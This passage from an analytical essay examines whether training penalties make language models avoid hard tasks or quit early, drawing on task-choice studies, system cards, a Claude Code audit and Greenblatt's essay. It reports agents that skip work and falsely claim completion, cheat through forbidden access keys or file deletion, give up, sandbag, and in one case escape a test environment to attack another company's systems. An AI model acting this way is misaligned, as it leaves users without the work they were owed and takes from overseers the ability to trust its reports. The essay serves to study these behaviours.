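However, the models had very little to lose by skipping. If a model has a 2% chance of solving a puzzle, skipping it lowers its score by 0.02 points on average, and skipping three such puzzles lowers it by 0.06 points out of a possible 20. Almost any other influence could outweigh that. For example, a model that counted the effort of an attempt as a loss of 0.03 points would be right to skip, and a mild habit of not presenting guesses as answers could also lead a model to skip. Even many replications of the result would be evidence of a slight push towards skipping, not of a strong aversion.

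The prompt may also have implied a penalty, because people usually offer a way to skip questions when wrong answers are penalized. The author considered and rejected this explanation, partly because the number of lifelines the chatbots used changed with the number offered, whereas a model acting as if there were a fixed penalty would always skip the same puzzles. But offering more lifelines could also suggest more strongly that the user expects the model to use them.

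In another version, the author gave the puzzles one at a time and revealed the correct answer after each. The chatbots then skipped more often. The author attributes this to lower confidence after failing, which is plausible, but lower confidence shouldn't matter when wrong answers aren't penalized. The extra skipping suggests that the chatbots were acting as if errors were penalized, though it doesn't show whether training or the prompt led them to do so.

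The comparison with base Llama is the weakest part. A base model continues text, and a list of puzzles is most naturally followed by a list of answers. It may have used no lifelines because it didn't follow the instructions, not because it worked out that skipping was pointless. One check would be whether the same model starts using lifelines when wrong answers lose points. If it doesn't, its perfect record at zero penalty isn't evidence that it worked this out.

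Monday, a chatbot that appears to be a sarcastic version of ChatGPT, also used no lifelines. If it runs on the same trained model as ChatGPT with different instructions, changing the prompt was enough to stop the skipping.

In a reply to a comment, the author added that when the puzzles were ethical dilemmas, the chatbots skipped the most emotionally demanding ones rather than the most intellectually difficult. This is hard to explain as avoidance of wrong answers, because an ethical dilemma often has no agreed right answer.

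The author reports consistent results across more than 40 runs, but tested only one make of base model and published no transcripts or table of results. The skipping is still believable, because GPT-4o also declined a few questions in Mohamadi and colleagues' tests when no penalty was stated. Those were hard science questions, and it hardly ever declined easy maths, so the lifelines result may depend heavily on the material and the wording.

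### A choice between two tasks

Most larger studies give a model two tasks and ask which it would like to do, with no option to skip. This design is much less informative about penalties than one with a skip option, although it seems like a natural way to look for an aversion to failure.

Suppose a model has a chance p₁ of succeeding at an easy task and p₂ at a hard one. With an error penalty of λ, choosing the easy task raises the average reward by

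(p₁ − p₂)(1 + λ).

The easy task has the higher expected score at every penalty, including zero. If the chances of success are 0.85 and 0.3, the easy task is better by 0.55 points at λ = 0 and by 5.5 points at λ = 9. A model that maximises its expected score should therefore choose the easy task even if nobody has ever penalised it for an error. The penalty affects the decision only when there is a third option with its own score, such as skipping, or when the tasks also differ in something else, such as effort.

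A model's preference for easier tasks is weak evidence that penalties taught it to avoid failure, since rewarding success would have the same effect. It is more surprising when a model prefers harder tasks, because maximising the chance of success can't explain that preference.

### Tedium is not difficulty

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models from ten providers. To measure "revealed" preferences, meaning what a model chooses when its choice has consequences, the researchers had the models do the tasks they picked. The researchers use "preference" to mean only a disposition to choose one thing over another, and they take no position on whether models have experiences.

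In one experiment, models chose between a shorter version of a task and a longer one with twice as many items. A model might choose between converting 5 temperatures and converting 10, for instance, or between 80 and 160. Three kinds of task were tedious: converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically and writing numbers as Roman numerals. The other three were creative: writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms. Each model made 900 choices.

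A model that always chose the shorter version, whatever the task, would be avoiding length rather than tedium. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues estimated how often each model chose the shorter version of tedious and creative tasks at a range of output lengths, then subtracted the creative rate from the tedious rate. A model that chose the shorter version 80% of the time for tedious tasks and 50% of the time for creative ones would have a gap of 0.3, while one that chose it 80% of the time for both would have a gap of zero.

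Models usually chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative, and this gap was larger in more capable models. The correlation with capability was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering. Among the nine that don't, it was 0.58, which could easily be due to chance. The more capable reasoning models chose shorter tedious tasks and longer creative ones.

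A general penalty on length can't explain this, because it would favour the shorter version of creative tasks too. The experiment also provides little evidence about difficulty, because converting the hundredth temperature is no harder than converting the first, and a model that avoids long lists of conversions might still choose a difficult proof. The result doesn't suggest that capable models avoid work in general, either. When Wang and colleagues told the models they had free time and gave them a terminal and web access, the more capable ones used the tools more and took more of the ten available turns.

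Tedium aversion could still be related to failure. The tedious tasks all had answers that a program could check, while the creative tasks had no answer key. If a model converts each temperature correctly 99.5% of the time, it has a 67% chance of getting a list of 80 entirely right, but only a 45% chance for a list of 160. A model trained by graders that require a perfect list would therefore have a reason to choose fewer conversions, but would not have the same reason to write fewer metaphors.

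A problem with this explanation is that more capable models should make fewer mistakes on simple conversions, yet they had the larger gap. A proper test would need tedious tasks that are impossible to get wrong.

Wang and colleagues also had the models choose which questions to answer from a mix of real Quora questions and artificial ones. The models tended to avoid questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. On the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players, a high chance of an unwelcome answer lowered a question's rating by 310 points. This means a model would choose an otherwise equal question without that drawback about 86% of the time.

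This seems closer to avoidance learned from bad feedback than tedium aversion is. Human raters may give low marks to honest answers they dislike, and Wang and colleagues suspect that RLHF is responsible. But these questions aren't necessarily hard, so a model could have learned to avoid displeasing people without learning to avoid tasks it is likely to fail.

In a third experiment, the models chose between tasks from different occupations. They favoured professional, scientific and technical work and avoided real estate. Wang and colleagues note that models have had extensive reinforcement learning on coding. Such training produces many failed attempts as well as successes. If failures alone taught models to avoid a kind of work, we might expect them to avoid technical work, though the successes may have outweighed the failures.

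The researchers argue that many of these preferences are "emergent", meaning that training objectives don't easily explain them. Companies want models to do tedious work and often reward them for it, so it would be odd to train them to avoid it. This is a good argument that developers didn't intend tedium aversion, but training could still have caused it as an unintended side effect, as the hypothesis about penalties proposes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that, without base models to compare, they can't tell which preferences came from pretraining.

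On the occupational tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favoured whichever task came first by odds of about 257 to 1. The researchers randomised the order and estimated this bias so that they could remove it from the ratings. Without such corrections, a model's answer to a single question about which task it prefers may mostly reflect the order of the options.

### Anthropic's tests of Claude

Anthropic has studied difficulty more directly. Several of its system cards, the long test reports it publishes with each major model, include experiments on task choice. The results have varied considerably from model to model.

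Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes an experiment in which researchers gave Opus 4 pairs of artificial tasks and told it to complete whichever it preferred. The tasks varied in difficulty, topic and likely effect on the world. The researchers calculated Elo ratings from 75 rounds of comparisons. Some options were ways to opt out, such as "Do nothing", and the researchers used the average rating of these as a baseline.

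Opus 4 had a weak preference for easier tasks, but as explained above, a reward for success could produce that without any penalty for failure. Comparing tasks with opting out is more useful, because opting out works like a skip. Among tasks with a positive or ambiguous effect, 90% rated above opting out, while 87.2% of harmful tasks rated below it. The model thus generally preferred ordinary work to doing nothing. This is evidence against a strong general aversion to attempting tasks, though it doesn't rule out an aversion to only the hardest ones.

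Almost a year later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reported the opposite preference. The experiment used 3,600 tasks, most of them based on the kinds of requests real users make. A language model scored each task's difficulty from 0 for a simple lookup to 10 for research-level work. Harder tasks tended to have higher preference ratings, and this correlation was stronger in Mythos Preview than in any other model Anthropic tested. The correlation also seemed stronger in more capable models.

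However, difficulty correlated strongly with novelty (0.76) and complexity (0.83), so Anthropic interprets the result as a preference for substantive tasks over trivial ones. Some follow-up tests support this interpretation. Mythos Preview showed a preference for inventing languages, but that preference was much weaker when the researchers reduced the task to writing a simple vocabulary list. Its preference for inventing systems of music, mathematics or ecology was as strong as its preference for inventing languages.

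A demanding task isn't always one that a model is likely to fail. Inventing a language is demanding, but it has no single right answer, and a capable model may be almost certain to produce something acceptable. Penalties for failure should make a model avoid tasks on which its chance of success is low. The result is therefore good evidence that Mythos Preview doesn't avoid demanding tasks in general, but weaker evidence about tasks it expects to fail. The model may also choose a hard task and not finish it, and the same card describes it giving up on some tasks during training.

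Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of difficulty. The researchers generated families of tasks in which they varied one property and tried to keep the rest fixed. They measured how often the model chose each version over a fixed set of other tasks. Sonnet 5 chose moderately difficult tasks more often than very easy or very hard ones. Anthropic suggests that the model prefers tasks that are neither boring nor intractable.

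The drop at the hard end fits the hypothesis, but a model that simply favoured tasks it could complete would show the same drop. Sonnet 5 favoured high-stakes tasks, more so than the other models in the comparison. This fits the hypothesis less well, because a model with a broad aversion to serious mistakes would be expected to avoid such tasks. However, the stakes were for the imagined user, not for the model's reward.

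A preference for moderate difficulty could also help reconcile the earlier results. A model that likes medium tasks best will seem to prefer hard work if a test has many trivial tasks, and easy work if it has many near-impossible ones. So the change between Opus 4 and Mythos Preview may come partly from the change in tasks. The trend within the Mythos Preview tests is more trustworthy, because Anthropic ran the same evaluation on several Claude models.

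Anthropic ran all of these tests on its own models. It designed the tasks, decided what counted as difficult and chose which results to publish. It also trains its models to have particular character traits, and their choices of task may partly reflect that training. Outsiders can't easily repeat the work on Mythos Preview because Anthropic never released that model for general use. Independent tests such as those by Wang and colleagues help, but they measured tedium, so they can't confirm the results on difficulty.

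As the developer, Anthropic has the advantage of being able to test its models before release and look inside them, but some of its findings complicate its own results. When it reworded the question for Mythos Preview, the model's task rankings mostly stayed similar, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.89. But when it asked which task was most helpful, the ranking had a correlation of only 0.48 with the original. An assistant at work is supposed to do what is helpful, so its free choices may be a poor guide to how hard it works for a user.

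Models may also recognise that they are in a test. Anthropic reports that, judging by its internal activity, Sonnet 5 seemed largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use, although this had so far had only modest effects on its behaviour. Wang and colleagues argue that this is less of a problem for choice tests than for most others, because it usually isn't obvious which choice would look good. Their argument is reasonable for a choice between sorting 40 words and sorting 80, but less convincing for a choice between an easy task and a challenging one, because the model may have learned that a good assistant welcomes a challenge.

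### Reported motivation and belief in one's ability

A model's choice may also depend on whether it expects to be able to do the task. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, to rate on a scale up to 100 how motivated they were to do each of about 1,300 tasks. The ratings were fairly stable when the researchers asked again, and differed a lot between kinds of task. Coding tasks tended to get high ratings, and repetitive tasks, such as counting to a billion, got low ones.

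The models also rated five possible components of motivation. Interest, challenge and value tended to rise and fall together, and Nahum and colleagues describe these as "want". Mastery and fear formed a second group, which they describe as "able". Tasks that scored well on either group tended to have higher overall motivation, but the relationship was stronger for "want". More challenging tasks therefore tended to be more motivating, much as Mythos Preview tended to choose more difficult tasks.

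These ratings are self-reports, but they did predict behaviour to some extent. When the models chose between two tasks in separate sessions, the task they consistently chose had a motivation rating about 12 points higher on average. The researchers told the models in the prompt that they would have to do the task, but stopped each response after the choice. In another experiment, in which the models did carry out tasks, reported motivation correlated positively with performance, at 0.33 to 0.41 depending on how the researchers asked about motivation. Motivation could improve performance, or a model may report more motivation for tasks it is good at.

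The most relevant experiment changed what the models were told about one of the two tasks. When they were told "This task is likely too difficult for you" and that effort would make no difference, they strongly avoided that task. This shows that a belief about failure can affect what a model chooses. But telling a model that effort makes no difference is close to telling it not to bother, so we can't tell how much of the avoidance came from the stated difficulty.

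Threatening a punishment made models more likely to choose the task. If they had learned to avoid any task where failure is penalized, they would probably have chosen the other task. They may have treated the threat as a sign that the user wanted the task done.

A model's rating of its own mastery may differ from its measured chance of success. A model that underestimates itself may avoid a task even if it doesn't generally dislike hard work. An overconfident model may choose a task it will fail, and its mistaken belief would then hide any aversion to failure. To distinguish aversion from misjudgment, a choice test would have to penalize failure, ask the model to estimate its chance of success, and then force it to attempt the tasks it avoided.

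Nahum and colleagues also asked 162 participants how motivated either a typical human or a language model would be to do each of 60 tasks. The models' own ratings correlated with participants' expectations about humans (0.47) and about language models (0.39), even though the two sets of expectations were unrelated to each other. For instance, models reported being highly motivated to volunteer at an animal shelter, which participants expected of humans but not of language models.

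The researchers tentatively suggest that models learn human patterns of motivation from pretraining text, and that later training teaches them what people expect of an AI assistant. They leave the question open because they tested only finished models. The tests by Wang and colleagues and by Anthropic have the same limit. If a model reliably chooses a short list of conversions over a long one, whatever the order and wording, it has a disposition to do so. But it might have learned this from pretraining text in which people complain about dull work, from raters who liked brief answers to routine requests, or from graders that penalised any error in a long list, and the choice alone doesn't show which.

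The trend with capability doesn't settle this either, because more capable models also differ from weaker ones in size, pretraining data and post-training. Testing the base and tuned versions of the same model would narrow the possibilities, if the base model could follow the test. But if only the tuned version avoided the long list, we still wouldn't know whether instruction tuning, human ratings or a penalty for errors was responsible.

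## Reports from deployed systems

A model that chooses a hard task may still leave it half done. Most evidence on whether models finish their work comes from people who use AI agents for long jobs, and they usually report impressions rather than counts. The main exception is a dispute over Claude Code in spring 2026.

### The Claude Code audit

In April, Stella Laurenzo, a director in the AI group of the chipmaker AMD, filed a complaint about Claude Code on the code-sharing site GitHub. TechRadar quotes her as writing that every senior engineer on her team had reported similar experiences. The complaint included an analysis of 6,852 sessions. Ben Vanik did the analysis, according to *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026). He published the full figures as benvanik (2026) in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. He had Claude Opus 4.6, the model the complaint was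 about, go through the logs and write the report.

The logs cover work on compilers and graphics drivers from 30 January to 1 April. In the table, a tool call is one action by the agent, such as opening a file or running a command.

| Measure | 30 Jan to 12 Feb | 13 Feb to 7 Mar | 8 to 23 Mar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the agent hadn't recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
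| Visible self-corrections per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

Vanik also wrote a script that checked the agent's last message whenever the agent tried to stop. If the message contained one of more than 30 phrases, such as "good stopping point" or "should I continue", the script made the agent carry on. This happened 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before then. The published breakdown adds up to only 149 cases: 73 for disowning a failure (for instance, by calling it an existing issue), 40 for asking permission to continue, 18 for suggesting a good place to stop, 14 for citing a "known limitation" or leaving something for later, and 4 for blaming the length of the session.

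The jump from zero is less impressive than it looks, because Vanik added each phrase after a particular incident, and a list built from March's complaints will match more messages in March. The script also couldn't distinguish a bad excuse from a true statement. It blocked any message containing "pre-existing", on the principle that every failing test was the agent's own fault.

The user's work changed at the same time, from one to three simultaneous sessions in February to five to ten or more, across ten projects, in early March. The baseline is also small. In that first period, the agent made 72 edits to files it hadn't read, which was 6.2% of the total, so it made about 1,200 edits, compared with about 15,000 in the third period. The number of files read per edit was already falling during the baseline, from 21.8 in the first few days to 5.2 in the week of 9 February.

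These problems make the size of the decline uncertain, but they probably don't explain all of it. A heavier workload might lead to more interruptions, but it's harder to see why it would make an agent edit files without reading them.

### Anthropic's explanation

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three product changes, none of which involved retraining a model.

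| Change | In effect | Overlap with the audit's data |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort setting lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Last four weeks |
| Bug that repeatedly deleted the agent's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Last week |
| Instruction to keep messages short | 16 to 20 April | None |

Anthropic lowered the effort setting, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts, because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. A bug came from an attempt to save money on sessions idle for more than an hour. The program was supposed to clear old reasoning once when the user came back, but it kept doing so at every turn, so the agent continued working with less and less memory of why it had made its earlier choices.

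The third change told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more. Anthropic removed lines from its instructions one at a time to see what each did, and one evaluation showed that this line caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. This is the cleanest evidence in the case because only the instructions varied. It shows that a line of text can make a model's work worse without any change in training, though it doesn't measure how often the model stops early.

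However, Anthropic introduced the instruction two weeks after Laurenzo's data ended, so it can't have caused the "laziness" in her audit, though Nolan mentions it as one of the causes. The lower effort setting is a much better candidate, since it took effect four days before the audit's worst period began.

The three changes don't explain the decline in February, though, because it came before them. Vanik estimated the length of the model's hidden reasoning from a signature attached to each block of it, and found that the median block had shrunk from about 2,200 characters to about 720 by late February. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, pointed to the arrival of Opus 4.6 with "adaptive thinking", in which the model decides how long to think, as the default from 9 February. Some of the decline may therefore reflect the new model's different training, but this can't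 be separated from the effect of the new mode using the published evidence.

Adaptive thinking also makes it hard to tell the effect of a setting from a learned habit. In a later reply, Cherny examined five transcripts from a user whose requests had all used high effort. The model had done no reasoning on the turns where it made things up, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. The company chose the adaptive mode, but that mode leaves the amount of reasoning on each turn to the model, which presumably learned when to reason during training.

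The model invented a version number, part of a code identifier and a list of software packages, all of which it could probably have looked up. One would expect a model that was avoiding likely failure to skimp on the hardest turns, so this looks more like a misjudgement of which turns needed care. Cherny suggested turning adaptive thinking off as a temporary fix. One user replied that this made a huge difference, and another that the results were still poor.

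InfoQ (2026) notes that Anthropic's account doesn't verify every claim in the audit, although the symptoms match closely. Anthropic's tests had missed the problems, partly because its staff used different versions of the program. Outsiders who see an agent put less work into tasks are even less likely to work out why.

### Giving up and signs of distress

The behaviour in Laurenzo's complaint was mostly haste, but Claude Mythos Preview sometimes gave up openly, even though it tended to prefer harder tasks in Anthropic's choice tests. *Section 5*, a set of notes on the welfare chapter of the model's system card, lists several reported cases in which the model claimed that a task was too difficult and refused to continue. According to the notes, these may be more than isolated incidents.

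This field report matches the hypothesis most closely, because the model openly declined the tasks and gave difficulty as its reason. But nobody has published results from making the model attempt the same tasks, so it may have been right that it couldn't do them. In that case, refusing was better than submitting broken work.

The same chapter covers apparent affect, the emotional tone of what the model writes. Language models rated 75.4% of the model's training transcripts as neutral, 18.4% as mildly positive, 3.6% as mildly negative and 0.1% as strongly negative. The negative ones were linked to repeated failure at a task and to breakdowns in reasoning, including "answer thrashing", in which the model goes back and forth between answers. In deployment, between 88% and 96% of transcripts were neutral, and negative affect appeared almost only when the model had failed and the user criticised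 it. Anthropic's card has a separate section on distress after failure and the behaviour it drives.

These findings don't establish that the model learned to give up because failure became unpleasant for it. A negative tone after failure could be a learned response to penalties, but people also write that way when something keeps going wrong. The figures also don't show whether the model was more likely to give up after its tone turned negative.

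One Claude user has reported that earlier models took on a demoralised tone after only a few setbacks, and often misbehaved once they had. Describing failed tests as useful information seemed to help. If an experiment confirmed this, it would show that how a user presents failure affects persistence, though encouragement might work just as well on a model that was imitating discouraged people.

Claude Mythos 5, which followed in June 2026, reportedly had the strongest preference for difficult tasks of any model tested. But Mythos Preview had a similar preference and still gave up, so this result is little evidence that Mythos 5 persists at hard tasks.

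### Work that only looks finished

In the April 2026 Redwood Research essay on Claude, Ryan Greenblatt describes giving Opus 4.5 a small research project that involved reproducing a published paper. He told it to work on its own and be thorough, but it often skipped substantial parts and didn't mention this in its report. Its reports on large jobs tended to contain long lists of finished items, sometimes with checkmarks, which made the work look complete.

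Greenblatt tried several ways to stop this. He gave the agent a checklist to go through before finishing, but it skipped steps. He then set up a script, similar to Vanik's, that let the agent stop only after it had written a sentence promising that it had completed the whole checklist. Sometimes it wrote the sentence without having done so. Splitting the job into smaller tasks and having a second agent assign any missing work helped more. His final system mostly solved the problem, but it made the work slower and more bloated.

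Making an agent continue after it stops is roughly equivalent to a forced attempt. If it can then finish the missing parts, it didn't stop because the work was beyond it. But Greenblatt also found that a very thorough checklist made Opus 4.6 perform worse overall, because the model spent too long on unproductive checks, so stopping early was sometimes reasonable.

The timing of the stops suggests another cause. Opus 4.5 often finished just before it filled its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Greenblatt suspects that running out of room was risky in training, which would make this an example of the cut-off penalties discussed earlier. Opus 4.6 has a window of a million tokens but tended to stop at around 500,000 to 700,000. Avoiding the limit can't fully explain that, unless the model had learned to stop after a certain amount of work.

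Greenblatt calls the general pattern "apparent-success-seeking", meaning that the model tries to look as though it has done well. He thinks it consists of many learned habits rather than a single deliberate aim. One habit resembles what the avoidance hypothesis predicts. The models were reluctant to test whether a whole program worked and preferred narrow tests that were almost certain to pass. Greenblatt guesses that failed tests were associated with low rewards in training, and that the models therefore learned to avoid seeing them.

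### Why a penalty can lead to false completion

At first sight, the two explanations predict different behaviour. A model that avoids failure should openly decline a task it expects to fail, because declining keeps it from being wrong. A model that tries to look successful should instead hand in something and call it finished, because a refusal looks like failure. Most of the behaviour Greenblatt describes is of the second kind.

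However, the same reward could produce either behaviour, depending on the grader. Suppose an agent leaves out part of a job, reports the job as finished, and gets caught with probability g. If it earns 1 when the grader misses the omission and loses λ when the grader notices, the break-even rule applies with 1 − g as the chance of success. The false report therefore beats an open refusal that earns 0 whenever

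g < 1/(1 + λ).

Declining becomes the better choice only if the grader catches more than half of all omissions at λ = 1, or more than a tenth at λ = 9. If the grader scores an open refusal as a failure, a refusal earns −λ, and the false report is at least as good however strict the grader is.

Penalties therefore lead models to decline tasks openly only when declining carries no penalty and graders catch enough omissions. Otherwise, a model that has learned to avoid penalties will make false reports and look exactly like one that aims to appear successful.

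Models can also learn to falsely report that a task is complete without any penalty for failure. As with the shortcuts discussed earlier, if reward doesn't depend on effort, the option more likely to pass is better. If an honest attempt would succeed 30% of the time and the grader misses 60% of omissions, a false report has the higher expected reward at every penalty λ, including zero. Field reports of false completion are therefore good evidence of weak grading, but they do little to show that penalties for failure caused the behaviour.

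The explanations differ more clearly on what Anthropic calls "overeagerness", in which an agent tries to succeed by doing things the user never wanted. Greenblatt's examples are using access keys the agent shouldn't use, deleting files and crossing security boundaries. He saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time on some kinds of very hard task without a clean automatic grader. A general aversion to hard tasks wouldn't explain this behavior, because a model with that aversion would give up sooner. A drive to appear successful could explain both cheating and skipped work.

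According to Nolan, OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its programming agent, Codex, sometimes claimed to have completed extremely difficult or impossible tasks, including changing code that didn't exist. This is over-attempting as defined here, because an honest refusal was the only correct response.

### Replies to Greenblatt

Critics of the essay mostly accept what Greenblatt saw but disagree about what it means. One objection is that current models usually admit to unfinished work when asked directly, which a model intent on deceiving people wouldn't do. Greenblatt agrees that they usually admit it, and doesn't claim that they are plotting anything.

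Another objection is that the behaviour may come from a lack of skill. A model that can't keep track of a long list of requirements will leave some out, and a model with poor judgement won't see that the omission matters. Greenblatt concedes that lack of skill could partly explain many of his examples. But it doesn't easily explain a case that one programmer described in reply to the essay. Claude would identify the right fix for a problem, say it would take too long, and apply a patch instead. When the programmer made it remove the patch, it carried out the proper fix, usually in less time than the patch had taken. If this account is accurate, the model was under-attempting, or it badly misjudged how much work the proper fix would take.

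Greenblatt's use of the models also limits what one can conclude, because he often gives them very hard tasks that are difficult to check and lets them run for a long time without supervision. He expects these problems to be less common in ordinary programming, and has heard that Codex is less prone to them. He put the chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year at about 70%, and was more confident of this for early stopping than for exaggerated reports. Later models may therefore behave differently from these two.

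### A fixation on finishing

Some critics of heavy reinforcement learning have nearly the opposite worry about the same training. They argue that training a model on tasks it mostly fails teaches it to prioritize completing the task over everything else, including the user's intentions and the developer's rules. Supporters of this view cite incidents such as one Nolan describes, in which two OpenAI models broke out of their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked another company's systems. They also cite Anthropic research that reportedly found internal activity resembling desperation in models that kept failing a task, and linked it to cheating.

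The programmer Armin Ronacher gives a milder example from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. He found that it could keep going for a very long time and came up with its own work. He suspects that training heavily rewarded success on long tasks and did little to punish bad code. The behavior he describes is the opposite of stopping early, though this is one person's impression of one model.

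So frequent failure in training might make a model give up or make it refuse to give up. The theory in the earlier sections suggests that the outcome depends on whether training lets the model decline a task without penalty. Training for programming agents mostly doesn't, so the fixation argument seems to fit them better than the avoidance hypothesis. But the fixation argument doesn't explain why Mythos Preview openly gave up, unless the model learned to do so in another part of its training.

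### Does an agent know that it is stopping early?

An early exit counts against the hypothesis if the agent believed it had finished. A model that loses track of a requirement over a long session isn't avoiding it. The Claude Code bug shows how this could happen, since an agent that has lost its earlier reasoning may no longer know what it planned to do next.

Greenblatt found that if he asked whether the agent had completed the full instructions, it typically answered right away that it hadn't. The agent could therefore recognize that its work was incomplete, but it may not have known this when it stopped. The question may have prompted it to compare its work with the instructions for the first time. Greenblatt is also unsure whether the model had this knowledge readily available before he asked.

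The messages that Vanik's script caught are more informative on this point. In 76 of the 149 cases in the breakdown, the agent asked whether to continue, proposed a stopping point, left something for later or blamed the length of the session. An agent that does any of these is admitting that work remains, so a mistaken belief that the task is finished can't explain these cases. But asking for permission to continue isn't always avoidance. An assistant might have learned to check with the user before making large changes, which would be good behaviour in many other settings.

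The script didn't search for phrases that falsely claim completion, so it would have missed most of what Greenblatt describes. Greenblatt checked for omissions but didn't count them. The two accounts therefore can't show whether models more often stop openly or falsely claim to have finished.

With better logs, researchers could check every job in a large and varied sample against its instructions. This could show how often agents leave work undone, whether they admit it, and whether harder parts are more likely to be missing. Comparing the results before and after a change in settings would also help developers find faults like those in Claude Code. But even complete logs wouldn't show whether a model stops because training penalised its failures, rewarded short work or failed to penalise omissions. Users see only the finished model, not the rewards used to train it.

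## Other explanations for the same behaviour

Deployment settings explained part of the Claude Code complaints, but a model could also stop early because it learned to from pretraining text or instruction-tuning examples, because it is unable to do more, or because it is deliberately holding back.

### Imitation of people

Pretraining text contains many examples of people giving up. Students leave exam questions blank, programmers mark unfinished code "to do", and forum users say they don't have time to check something. A model that learned to continue such text might also give up on similar tasks, even if nobody ever penalised it for failing.

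Models may also avoid some tasks because they repeat human estimates of how long the work takes. Some of the best evidence for this is the excuses they give, such as Claude's claim that a proper fix would take too long when it could finish the fix quickly. A human programmer might have needed days. A penalty for failure could explain why a model would skip the fix, but not why it would estimate the time so poorly. A model that repeats human estimates would often make this mistake.

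However, the source of an excuse may not explain why the model stopped. If a grader overlooks missing work, training can reinforce stopping early along with whatever excuse the model gave.

Pretraining text is also biased in the other direction. People who can't answer a question on a forum usually don't reply, and most published programs and articles are finished. A model that imitated this text would attempt nearly everything, as the base Llama model did in the lifelines experiment. The pretraining explanation is therefore incomplete without a reason why an assistant would imitate the people who give up rather than the people who finish.

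One possible explanation is that models learn different characters from text, and that post-training selects and adjusts one of them. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) looked for patterns of internal activity that correspond to character traits. In OLMo-3, an open model, the patterns appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Post-training changed how the traits were expressed, but researchers could still use the patterns to steer the model afterwards. The study covered only four traits, so laziness may not work the same way.

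*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) summarises other research that suggests the same thing. Behaviour that a model learned in pretraining is hard to remove in post-training, and reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the model it started from. If pretraining produced a habit of giving up, that habit could therefore survive later training.

### The winter hypothesis

In December 2023, some ChatGPT users proposed that the model had become lazy because people slow down before the holidays. One user, Mike Swoopskee, suggested that the model had learned from its training data that people put off bigger projects until the new year (Science Times, 2023).

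This idea was easy to test because developers can state the date in a model's system prompt, the instructions it receives before the user's message. Rob Lynch, who worked at a legal data company, gave GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task 477 times with a May date in the prompt and 477 times with a December date. According to Lynch's post, which Willison (2023) copied to his own blog, the average response length was 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December. Lynch's statistical test put the probability of chance alone producing such a large difference at less than one in four million.

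Others disputed the result. DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* reports that Ian Arawjo, a researcher at Harvard, objected that response lengths don't follow the bell curve that Lynch's test assumes. Arawjo found no significant difference with a more suitable test. The shape of the distribution matters little when comparing averages of 477 responses, so the objection alone isn't decisive. But CIO Dive reported that some users had trouble reproducing the result.

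Even if the effect was real, it was small. The December responses were 5% shorter on average, and judging by Lynch's figures, lengths varied within each month by about three times that difference. Few users would notice such a change, and a slightly shorter program isn't necessarily worse. Lynch also compared only two months, using one task.

Fortune (2024) reported in February that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said ChatGPT should be much less lazy. He acknowledged the complaints but didn't confirm a cause.

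The winter hypothesis never got good support, but its reasoning was sound. A reward for working code has no obvious connection to the month, so a reliable December effect would have been strong evidence that the model was imitating people.

### Training on different text about AI

People have also written a great deal about lazy chatbots since 2023, and later models have presumably trained on some of it. Turner (2025), in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, argued that training models on predictions of badly behaved AI may make them behave badly. If so, complaints about lazy AI could make later models lazier. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* replies that a few more stories are a negligible addition to the training text.

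In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the general idea by pretraining four models with 6.9 billion parameters, changing only the text about AI. One model trained on ordinary text, and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For the other two, they added artificial stories, articles and papers about AI systems, which behaved badly in one model's data and well in the other's. These additions made up about 1% of the training data.

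They then gave each model thousands of questions, each with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, or against what the developers or users would want. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action. The added documents described situations like those in the first set of questions, but none matched the second set.

| Pretraining text about AI | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
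|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

This is good evidence that text about AI can affect how a model answers such questions. But adding bad examples had a small effect that didn't extend to the other questions. After all four models received the same instruction tuning and training on people's preferences, the model with added bad examples chose misaligned actions less often than the ordinary one. So text about lazy AI won't necessarily make a model lazy.

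The experiment also didn't measure effort. Some questions were about sandbagging, but the model only had to choose between two descriptions. A model might choose the hard-working option and still stop halfway through a real job. Tice and colleagues didn't use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, so they couldn't test whether the effect would persist after it.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested this in March 2026 on a model similar to its o4-mini. Researchers trained one copy on about 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents about good AI behaviour, another on a similar amount about bad behaviour, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason, partly through reinforcement learning on maths, programming and other questions.

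The copies still differed on Tice and colleagues' questions, though by less than in the original study. Their average scores in agent tests didn't differ significantly. Some of these tests checked for intentional underperformance, so of these experiments they come closest to testing effort. The result suggests that reinforcement learning can outweigh what a model has read about AI. However, the added documents were mostly about dramatic choices, such as whether to deceive an overseer, and OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary.

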